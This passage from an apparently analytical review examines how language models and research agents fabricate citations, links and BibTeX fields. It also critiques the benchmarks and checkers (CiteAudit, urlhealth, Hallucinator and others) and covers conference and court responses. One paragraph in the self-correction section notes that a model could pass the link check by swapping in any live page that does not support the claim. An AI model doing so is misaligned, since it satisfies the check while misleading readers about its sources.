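The other four baselines are also odd, but because their false-positive rates on the two sets differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if a model's true rate were the same on both sets, samples of this size would usually produce a difference of half a point or more. One such match would be unremarkable, but four make it doubtful that the natural set provides an independent check on the altered one.

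### Searches that nobody can verify

Shi and colleagues were surprised that the commercial models did so poorly, so they tried them in web interfaces that show some of the models' reasoning. Even when explicitly told to search, the models did not reliably run verifiable searches. When an answer seemed to draw on outside evidence, the source of that evidence was often unclear.

The commercial baselines therefore can't be clearly classified as either direct prompting or agentic checking. A verdict from GPT-5.2 may rest on a database record, memory, or both. If the model searched more often in one test than in the other, its false-positive rate could differ between them even if the references were equally difficult.

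In CiteAudit, by contrast, the harness runs the search and passes the results to the judge. The comparison may show that guaranteeing a search works better than asking a model to search. But a harness can guarantee a search for a single model just as easily, as HALLMARK's cascade did.

### What removing a component shows

An earlier version of the paper includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to measure its contribution. The revised version has none. The earlier experiment used the natural set:

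| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.1% | 100% | 92.5% | 2.3 |
| No scholar agent | 88.5% | 68.4% | 77.2% | 1.9 |
| String matching instead of the judge | 22.5% | 100% | 36.7% | 0.8 |
| No web search | 81.0% | 95.5% | 87.7% | 18.4 |

The judge's contribution is the most convincing result. Without the judge, the system compared fields letter by letter and flagged a great many real references because of abbreviations, small typing errors and differences in format. The exact-match formula therefore does not describe the full system, whose precision depends on a language model that ignores unimportant differences.

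The other two results conflict with the published algorithm. The full system flags a reference only if both searches fail to confirm it. Without the scholar agent, a failed web search alone should trigger a flag, so the system should flag everything it flagged before and perhaps more. Its recall could not fall, yet reported recall fell from 100% to 68.4%. The same reasoning applies to removing the web search. Either the system doesn't follow the algorithm as written, or the shortened versions used different rules. The full system's precision in this experiment, 86.1%, also differs from the 82.3% in the same version's main results.

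Even a consistent ablation of this kind would not test whether dividing the check among agents helps, because one agent never does the whole job. The ablation only removes sources of evidence and replaces a language model with string matching. The researchers could test the division by giving a single copy of Qwen3-VL-235B the same search results, memory and matching rules. CiteAudit does not include that model among its baselines in any form, so its comparison with them changes the model, the search and the division of labor at once.

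### A checker that did test its specialists

In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) criticize CiteAudit for giving only yes-or-no verdicts, with no category for unresolved evidence. Their newer multi-agent system, CiteTracer, sorts references into real, potential and hallucinated. A reference might be classed as potential if it names "Kate" for an author listed elsewhere as "Katherine", or gives a volume number that no database records. Three specialist judges, one for each category, handle the cases that simple matching doesn't settle.

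When Li and colleagues replaced the specialists with one general judge and kept the search results the same, the F1 score for potential errors fell from 95.8% to 20.8%. This supports specialization for ambiguous cases. But the specialist for those cases has detailed instructions with worked examples, such as a real conference paper whose listed publisher and location no database confirms. These instructions may account for some of the gain, and a single agent could follow them too.

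The advantage is much smaller for clear cases, and its size depends heavily on the test set. On 2,450 references in BibTeX format, GPT-5.5, a single model, labeled 96.7% of the hallucinated ones correctly and mislabeled at most 6.4% of the real ones as hallucinated. CiteTracer's figures were 99.8% and 3.3%. On potential errors, GPT-5.5's F1 score was only 43.8%, but in a separate test on 1,000 biomedical references it reached 92.8%, close to CiteTracer's 94.2%.

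CiteTracer also did much worse without access to scholarly databases. Its F1 score for real references fell from 97.0% to 31.4%, although it could still search the web and follow links.

Research on other tasks gives little reason to expect a general benefit from adding agents. *PACE* (2026) found an average multi-agent gain of −0.012, or practically none, across 114 comparisons that controlled for the amount of thinking or the number of steps. Results differ widely between tasks, however. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which also gave single and multi-agent systems equal step budgets, every multi-agent design beat the single agent on financial analysis, by 57% to 81%.

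*PACE* links such gains to tasks that divide into parallel parts. A bibliography divides easily because each reference can go to a separate process. CiteAudit handles four references at a time, which is faster but doesn't make any single verdict more accurate. The stages of checking one reference mostly depend on each other, because the judge can't compare a record that the search hasn't found yet.

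### RefLens: agents that read the source

RefLens, whose reference list supplied the example above, uses agents to detect misrepresentation instead. It checks whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. One agent extracts the citations from a PDF, and another downloads the cited papers. A third receives a whole paper and the citing sentence, and copies out the passages that most clearly support or contradict the claim. A fourth combines the results into a report on each reference.

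Copying the evidence word for word lets a simple text search expose an invented quotation. Lee and colleagues feed invalid quotations back to the model as examples of what to avoid. A real quotation can still be irrelevant, so a reader has to judge whether it supports the claim.

Lee and colleagues report no recall or false-positive rate for RefLens. They showed a demonstration to 35 students and researchers, who gave it an average of 4.15 out of 5 for information quality and trust. Those ratings measure how convincing RefLens looked to participants, who may not have known how often its verdicts were right.

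RefLens could download the paper in the Chelli reference and confirm that it supports the citing sentence, but still miss the two wrong authors. CiteAudit might detect the wrong authors, but it would accept a reference with correct bibliographic details even if the paper had nothing to do with the citing sentence.

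## urlhealth: agents that check their own links while writing

The checkers in the earlier sections examine finished text. A model that searches as it writes could avoid many bad citations, because it can cite documents it has just found. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. Legal publishers adopted RAG early and advertised it as a remedy for fabricated cases.

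### Legal research tools with retrieval

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools between March and May 2024. They registered 202 legal questions in advance, so that they could not choose questions based on the tools' errors, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which could not search, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

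Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate partly because it did not fully answer 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

In most of the published examples, the source is real but misrepresented. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and this one met that promise only in the narrow sense that its link led to a real decision.

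The tools have changed since then, and the newer independent tests measure somewhat different things. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), evaluators graded answers to 200 US legal research questions from July 2025. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) were 78–81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80%, but the specialists scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis appears in the results. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

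*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw and LexisNexis with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 83% for a tool from the researchers' own group. Westlaw often answered yes and cited a real provision on another subject. For example, it wrongly reported that Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and cited sections that do not authorize this. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Westlaw, because its tool accepted only 300 characters and the researchers had to shorten the background to each question.

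Errors from these products still reach courts. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in U.S. v. Farris (April 2026), a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. But people make mistakes without AI too. LLRX describes a randomized trial in which law students who used Vincent AI, another retrieval tool, had about the same hallucination rate as students who used no AI.

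### Stale links and fabricated links

Grading legal answers takes experts many hours. A program can test web links far more cheaply, although it learns only whether a page exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from models that search the web, in these steps:

1. The program asks the server for the status of the page. If the server rejects that kind of request, the program asks for the page itself.
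2. If the server returns an error or the connection fails, the link counts as dead. The exception is error 403 ("forbidden"), which publishers' sites often send to automated visitors.
3. The program looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages.
4. If the archive has a copy from any date, the link is stale, meaning that the page once existed. If it has none, the link counts as fabricated.

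Stale and fabricated links need different remedies. A stale link suggests that the search index is out of date, and a reader may still be able to open the saved copy, while a fabricated link suggests that the model composed the address itself.

If a real page disappeared before the archive saved it, the program counts its address as fabricated. The program can also miss a fabricated address if the site returns an ordinary page for any address and the archive has saved the page it returned.

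Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates conservative lower bounds, but they acknowledge in a footnote that missing snapshots inflate the rates. Their evidence for a lower bound mostly concerns links that the program never counted as dead. It doesn't show how many of the dead links without a snapshot were once real, so the rates could be too high or too low.

### Link errors in ten systems

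The main comparison uses DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Other researchers had already collected answers from 23 systems, and Rao and colleagues analyzed ten of those systems. Two are deep research agents, which search over many steps and write a long report. The other eight are search-augmented models, which answer a single query with the help of a search. The percentages are shares of each system's links.

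| System | Links | Dead | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
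| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The study reports 53,090 links from the ten systems, but the counts in the table add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all the DRBench systems with usable links.

Between 3% and 13% of the links were fabricated, depending on the system. The two agents together fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. This difference is weak evidence that agents in general fabricate more, because 73% of the agents' links came from Gemini and the pooled rate mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, had a lower rate than six of the eight search-augmented models.

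Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated 4.8% of its links with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. OpenAI's deep research agent, however, fabricated a smaller share than any of the company's four search-augmented models, so searching over more steps can go with either more or less fabrication. The gap between the two agents is wider when counted per report, because Gemini's reports averaged 113 links and OpenAI's 41. Gemini's agent produced about 15 fabricated links per report, and OpenAI's between one and two.

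Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent combining material from many pages may blend the pages' addresses into a plausible new one. They also suggest that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. They could not test either idea because neither company discloses how its agent works.

The dead links offer some indirect evidence of where the systems get their addresses. About 65% of the OpenAI agent's dead links had once been real pages, as one would expect if it copied addresses from a slightly outdated index. None of the roughly 110 dead links from the four search-augmented OpenAI models had a saved copy, so those models may have been writing addresses from memory even though they could search.

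### More links, and differences between fields

Rao and colleagues also gave three newer models questions from ExpertQA, a collection of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. The models produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% were dead. The researchers did not separate the dead links into stale and fabricated ones.

GPT-5.1 produced 46 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 28, with 9.4% dead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 11, with 4.2% dead. A long list of sources is therefore not evidence that each one is reliable. Across fields, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude, it reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where readers may have more need to check the source.

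These links came from the records of the models' searches instead of the text of their answers, so they probably include pages that a model found but never cited. The rates may therefore reflect the search engines as much as the models.

### Letting the model test its own links

The researchers turned their method into urlhealth, a free program of 83 lines that a model can call as a tool. It gives each link one of four labels:

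| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Live | The server returns the page normally |
| Dead | The server returns error 404 ("not found"), but the archive has a copy, so the link is stale |
| Likely hallucinated | The server returns error 404 and the archive has no copy |
| Unknown | The server returns any other code, or the connection fails |

In the experiment, a model searched the web, drafted an answer and sent its links to urlhealth. It replaced the links that failed and could test the replacements, over several rounds. GPT-5.1 and Claude could search and test links in the same turn. Google's software did not allow this, so Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn. Each model answered the same 435 ExpertQA questions. The first two rows show the main results, and the rest come from a more detailed breakdown of the links with urlhealth.

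| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead links without urlhealth | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Dead links with urlhealth | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Live | 78.0% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Stale | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Likely fabricated | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Unknown | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Links per question | 11.1 | 9.7 | 18.4 |

The headline results show a 26-fold reduction for GPT-5.1, 79-fold for Gemini and about 6-fold for Claude, but they don't match the breakdown. In the breakdown, stale and likely fabricated links together make up 2.4% for GPT-5.1 and 0.7% for Gemini, compared with headline figures of 0.6% and 0.1%. If the breakdown is right, all three models reduced their dead links by a factor of roughly seven to ten, which is still a large improvement but much more even across models.

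GPT-5.1's starting rate of dead links is also uncertain. It was 8.5% on the full ExpertQA set, about half the 16.0% reported here, even though urlhealth defines a dead link more narrowly. The smaller set of questions may explain some of the difference. GPT-5.1 also gave 46 links per question in the full test but only 11 with urlhealth, so some of its improvement may come from citing fewer pages.

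### Why GPT-5 nano kept the dead links

A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did badly in a preliminary version of the experiment. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were not live, and 48 fabricated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. The model called urlhealth and received the results, then proposed the same links again.

Rao and colleagues attribute this to weak tool use, which describes the failure more than it explains it. They did not test for a deeper cause. Perhaps the same address remained the most probable text each time the model rewrote its answer, despite the warning in the prompt.

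Whatever the cause, a better harness could have limited the damage. The experiment relied on the model to remove bad links, but ordinary software could have deleted every link labeled "likely hallucinated" before the user saw the answer. Some claims would then have had no source, which a reader would at least notice.

### Links that urlhealth could not classify

Between 10% and 20% of the links remained unknown, mostly because sites blocked automated visitors or limited how many pages they could request. The researchers opened 600 such links from the earlier ExpertQA test in a real browser controlled by software. Of these, 32% loaded as normal pages, 57% led to a paywall or another barrier on a working site, and 11% were dead.

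If the same shares apply to the self-correction experiment, unknown links would add one to two percentage points to each model's rate of dead links. The true rates with urlhealth would then be around 2% for Gemini and Claude and 3–5% for GPT-5.1, not below 1%.

Even this may be too optimistic, because the researchers counted all blocked links as "not dead". A barrier shows that the site works, but not necessarily that the page exists, since a made-up article address on a publisher's site could lead to the same barrier as a real one. Many of the blocked links led to academic publishers, so urlhealth is least informative about some of the sources that researchers cite most.

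### Live links that do not support the claim

A live link may also lead to a page that does not support the claim, as with the real case that Lexis+ AI attributed to an imaginary judge. OpenAI's deep research agent had one of the lowest fabrication rates in the link test, but Rao and colleagues report that in DRBench's own evaluation the cited page supported the claim only 78% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude with search.

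Self-correction could make this problem worse. When urlhealth reports a dead link, the model can pass the check by substituting any working page on the same topic, including one it has hardly read. The study did not check whether the replacement pages supported the answers, so the reduction in dead links may overstate how much the citations improved.

### Generating BibTeX entries with search

A model can also link to a live paper and still describe it incorrectly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, on 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each model received the title and first author of each paper and wrote a BibTeX entry for it. The study compared up to nine fields in each of the 2,793 entries with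 publishers' and database records.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. Most of the errors were omissions. About 10% of all fields were missing, while 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% came from a different paper or the wrong version. An author field counted as correct even if only the first author's surname matched. When the researchers required every surname to match, accuracy on that field fell from 91% to 80%.

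Accuracy depended mostly on how well known and how recent a paper was:

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, 2010–2022 | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 82.0% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% | 65.0% |

The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so the drop did not come from a failure to search. The number of sources doesn't explain it either, since Gemini was much more accurate than GPT-5 despite consulting a median of eight sources per entry to GPT-5's 50. Rao and Callison-Burch think models often find the right paper and then reconstruct its details from memory instead of copying them. The pattern fits that explanation, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from the companies' software where a model got each field.

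They tried to correct the entries with clibib, a program that retrieves a paper's record from databases without using a language model. In the single-stage version, the model searched for the paper, called clibib itself and wrote the entry. In the two-stage version, the harness ran clibib and gave the model its original entry alongside the database record, with instructions to use the database values if the titles matched. These are the percentages of correct fields:

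| Model | Web search only | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | Not possible | 94.9 |

The two-stage version raised the share of completely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the single-stage version. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that separating the search from the revision works better than asking a model to do both at once.

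However, the comparison favors the two-stage version. Its harness looked up each paper by the web address or DOI stored in the benchmark, while the single-stage model had to find the identifier itself. This help probably matters most when a model has found the wrong paper. For GPT-5, the two-stage version corrected 57% of the fields that came from a wrong source, while the single-stage version corrected only 15%. A researcher who already has the DOI would not need a language model to write the entry, because they could export the record directly.

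## Checkers in use on papers and court filings

The developers of the checkers in earlier sections usually tested their own tools, often on errors they had planted. Badalova and Mayr, of GESIS, a German social science institute, tested five free tools that other people had built. In July 2026 they published results for 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33.

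### Five free tools on the same references

| Tool | Bad references caught | Bad references missed | Good references accepted | Good references wrongly flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 | 55% | 28% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 | 73% | 75% |
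| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 | 97% | 51% |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, and missed nearly half of the bad references. About half of the flags from every tool except HalRef were wrong, even though almost a third of the references in the test were bad. The share of wrong flags would be even larger in an ordinary bibliography, where bad references are rarer.

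HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags did not help identify the bad ones here. It is designed for PDFs in the format of ACL, the language technology conference, and the three documents may have used other formats.

The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references come from one document, so that document's layout and subject could have strongly affected the recall figures. The 33 include references with wrong venues or faulty DOIs as well as references to works that may not exist, so the table doesn't show how many wholly invented papers each tool would catch.

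### How reading a PDF creates false flags

Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' mistakes to several causes, including errors in reading PDFs, gaps in the databases and limits on automated searches, but they don't count how many came from each. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn, who developed Hallucinator, do count their tool's mistakes by cause. They ran it on 50 papers from the NeurIPS conference in which the company GPTZero had found fabricated references. Hallucinator extracted 2,649 references and flagged 172. Stringhini and Blackburn checked the flags by hand and confirmed 107.

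Of the 65 false flags, 32 came from errors in reading the PDF or matching its text. For example, the software left a hyphen in a word that had been split across two lines, or mistook an author's name for the start of the title. Another 23 came from problems with author lists. A reference to a chapter may name the book's editor instead of the chapter's authors, and Crossref sometimes returned a record with no authors. The other 10 occurred because the databases lacked the work.

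By these numbers, Hallucinator wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the good references, compared with 39% in the GESIS test. The NeurIPS papers were probably easier for it, because its databases cover computer science well and its developers had tuned it on papers in that field. The developers were also still correcting errors in it from month to month.

Errors in reading PDFs can also invalidate estimates of how common fabrication is. In January 2026, Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. İlter repeated the audit after a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors. The November version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), withdraws the 17.0% figure and puts the fabrication rate at 0.14%.

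The first audit looked for DOIs with a text pattern that accepted letters, dots and slashes after a valid identifier. The PDF software often dropped the space after a DOI, so the pattern also matched the next word. For instance, it matched 10.1145/3544548.3581340 together with the word "URL" and the link that followed. That string did not resolve, so the program recorded the identifier as invented. The program shortened other DOIs to strings such as 10.48550/ar, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

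For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files instead of the PDFs. Of 9,012 scholarly references, 13 were fabricated. None of the 939 citations flagged in January was among them, so the first audit had zero precision and zero recall. At least 652 of the 939 were correct references to real works, and 208 matched no reference in the source files and were probably fragments of tables or captions.

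The new rate is also somewhat uncertain, because İlter judged the doubtful references with help from Claude and no second person checked the verdicts. But even if all four unresolved references were fabricated, the rate would be only 0.19%.

### Offline title matching and web search

HalluCiteChecker and RefChecker represent two different approaches to the check. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, wanted a tool that reviewers could run on a laptop without sending a confidential manuscript to an outside service. They also avoided generative AI, because some conferences restrict its use in peer review. The tool works in three steps:

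1. It finds the reference list in the PDF and separates the references.
2. A small neural network labels the parts of each reference and picks out the title.
3. The tool compares the title with local copies of three computer science collections: the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP. It accepts the reference if the similarity is at least 0.9.

The tool calculates similarity from the share of characters that must change to turn one title into the other. HALLMARK's altered title "Attention Is All You Want" differs from the real one in 4 of 25 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.84, so the tool would flag it. Four changes in a 60-character title would give 0.93, and the tool would accept the fake.

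In its standard form, the tool ignores authors, venues and DOIs, which probably explains many of its 15 misses in the GESIS test. Its collections also lack most work outside computer science, so it would flag many correct references in a history or medical paper.

RefChecker searches five online databases and compares titles, authors and other details. Russinovich explains in *RefChecker* that when a reference looks suspicious, a language model also searches the web. If the model finds a more likely source than the first database match, the program compares the reference with that source before giving a verdict.

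This should reduce false alarms about works missing from the databases, but RefChecker still wrongly flagged 16 more good references than HalluCiteChecker did. One likely reason is that it compares more details, any of which can differ from a database record even when the reference is good. RefChecker also separates errors and warnings from judgments that a reference is hallucinated, and Badalova and Mayr don't explain whether they counted a warning alone as a flag.

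### The AtomGPT checker

The reference checker on AtomGPT, a website for scientific AI, combines title, author and journal into one score. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe how a language model splits a reference into fields and a program searches Semantic Scholar for similar papers. The program scores each field from 0 to 100 against the best match:

Score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

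A reference with 80 points or more counts as verified, one with 60 to 79 as partial, and one with fewer than 60 as likely hallucinated.

The researchers tested the tool on 100 fabricated references that GPTZero had published from NeurIPS papers. It labeled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and six "verified". Recall is 94% if "partial" counts as a flag and 66% if it doesn't. They didn't test any genuine references, so the result doesn't measure false alarms.

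The weights limit what the tool can detect. An exact title earns 60 points by itself, so a fake citation that copies a real title can never be rated likely hallucinated, even if every author is invented. If the software extracts no authors, it uses the title score in their place, and the same fake would get at least 85 points and pass as verified.

Neralla and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that mismatched authors drive the detections. The average author score was almost as low for the partial references (8.1) as for the likely hallucinated ones (3.5), while the average title scores were much further apart (93.6 and 45.9). The title therefore mostly determined which of the two labels a fake received. The author score mattered more for fakes with convincing titles, because it kept them from passing as verified.

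A failed search can also count as a correct detection in this test. If Semantic Scholar rejects a request and returns no papers, the reference gets zero points and the label "likely hallucinated", which is scored as correct because every reference in the set is fake.

### Two audits of NeurIPS papers

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 hallucinated references from just over 50 papers. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the conference. Its software flags any reference it can't find online, and a person then confirmed each of the 100 listed.

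Some of the citations are obviously fake, such as one that lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and several with arXiv numbers that end in "XXXX". A less obvious one cites MuSR, a real paper, but leaves out two authors, adds another and gives the wrong conference. Shmatko and colleagues exclude spelling mistakes and dead links, which people often produce, but treat added or missing authors as a sign of AI.

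One research team replied that a mistake had occurred when the reference was generated, and supplied the real paper it had meant to cite. GPTZero published the correction but kept the entry on its list. Other authors corrected their papers directly. By the time Stringhini and Blackburn ran their test, the proceedings contained corrected versions of 26 of the 100 references. In the same papers, Stringhini and Blackburn also found 36 fabricated references that were missing from GPTZero's list.

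GPTZero advertises that its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It acknowledges a higher false-positive rate but doesn't give a number for it. In the CiteAudit tests described earlier, the tool caught less than three-quarters of the bad references.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, used RefChecker to examine accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. They counted a reference as failing only if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed, but some award-winning papers had likely hallucinated references. About one in twenty of the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two.

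The one-in-twenty figure is much higher than GPTZero's result of about 1% of scanned papers with at least one confirmed case. GPTZero published only examples that a person had verified, and its list is incomplete. The higher figure is based on references that are likely to be hallucinated, and it is very sensitive to false flags. The NeurIPS papers in Hallucinator's test averaged 53 references, so if a checker wrongly flagged 0.7% of references at random, about one such paper in twenty would have two or more false flags. Russinovich and colleagues also found increases at several conferences after ChatGPT's release, which random errors alone wouldn't explain, so many of the flags are probably right.

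### What conference organizers did after a flag

ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions. The organizers used a system that extracted the references and searched for them in several databases and on the web. The program chairs acknowledge that the system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it would flag a cited paper if the authors had translated its non-English title into English.

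Area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, therefore examined the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. The chairs desk-rejected (rejected without further review) every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

They report 779 desk rejections for violations of every kind, but not how many were for this reason. In an earlier scan of 300 ICLR submissions, GPTZero had confirmed a fabricated reference in 50. If those 300 were typical, more than 3,000 submissions would have had one. ICLR rejected far fewer, perhaps because the 300 weren't typical, because its screening missed many, or because some were among the 5,042 papers that authors withdrew during the process. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had since hired the company to check future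 submissions.

ACL ran its check later, on the final versions of papers it had already accepted. An automated system flagged references, and the program chairs and senior area chairs confirmed that each one did not exist. The program chairs found such references in over 100 papers and rejected them all. They did not name the system in their statement, though one of them, David Jurgens, developed HalRef.

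The ACL chairs did not try to determine whether a person or a model had written the references, because their policy forbids fabrication by either. Their statement does not mention an appeal, and a later update requires the authors to go through the normal resubmission process. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) had already identified nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025.

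Stringhini and Blackburn ran Hallucinator on submissions to two smaller conferences where they were program chairs. They found fabricated references in 8 of 408 submissions to ACSAC 2025, a security conference, and in 11 of 298 submissions to ICWSM 2026, a social media research conference. They looked up every flagged reference in Google Scholar themselves. One fake was so plausible that its supposed author, another program chair, had to check a list of their own publications.

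Some fabricated works have entries on Google Scholar because AI-generated papers on arXiv cited them and Google Scholar indexed the citations. A reviewer who relies only on a search there could accept a fabricated citation, so it is safer to look for the cited paper itself.

In two smaller checks, human review found that most suspicious references were not fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined computing education papers and found that most suspicious references were ordinary errors or valid variants, but 30 references in 14 papers were hallucinated. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from two academic search tools that retrieve real papers. The checking software marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven referred to real works.

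### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, penalizes the author instead of only rejecting the paper. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained the penalty in May 2026. As 404 Media quoted him, authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will.

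Dietterich's examples include hallucinated references and comments the model left in the text, such as an offer to change a summary. Tay notes that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. Dietterich also discussed it in an interview with Nature. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers it misses.

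The examples differ in how strongly they show that a language model was used. A leftover chatbot comment is hard to explain in any other way. A reference that a checker can't find is weaker evidence, since the checker may have misread the PDF or searched an incomplete database. Even when a reference is certainly wrong, the author may have copied it from a faulty record.

### Court sanctions and rules

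Courts also punish people for bad citations, but the measures Demir describes assign the checking to the people who write the documents, not to a screening program. Appeals courts have responded to unverified citations with fees, fines and referrals to the bar. Demir cites Noland v. Land of the Free, a 2025 California decision, and Whiting v. City of Athens, which the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court decided in March 2026.

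Legal research products do not remove the risk. Demir mentions Mercante v. Tarzia, a case in a New York federal court in which the author of court filings admitted relying on Westlaw's AI for legal propositions without checking them. The court issued its order on October 2, 2026. The public tracker of AI errors in court also lists some orders that judges wrote.

Three measures in California and Texas differ in whom they cover:

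| Measure | Who must act | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Rule of Court 10.430 | Courts | Adopt policies on using generative AI that address hallucinated output | In effect since September 1, 2025 |
| State Bar of California proposal | Lawyers | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Comments closed August 6, 2026; not yet adopted in October |
| Supreme Court of Texas proposal | Anyone who signs a filing | Represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval on June 26, 2026 |

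The Texas proposal should apply to people without a lawyer, who account for a growing share of the fabrications in court filings. The State Bar's rule would apply only to lawyers. But the California wording requires them to check that authorities exist and are accurate, so a lawyer who cites a real case for something it never held would clearly violate it. It is less clear whether such a holding is "fabricated" under the Texas wording.

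A court could start screening filings with CourtListener's free lookup, but a clerk would have to search another database for the Westlaw and Lexis numbers that the lookup can't find. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested would do more of this work, but the clerk would also have to check the agents' false alarms.

A lawyer whose real citation is wrongly flagged as fabricated can answer by producing the decision, if the court asks before it punishes anyone. The judge in Mata v. Avianca asked for copies first. Producing the decision may be harder for a person without a Westlaw subscription, even if they copied a correct citation from another document.

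### Who bears the cost of a mistake

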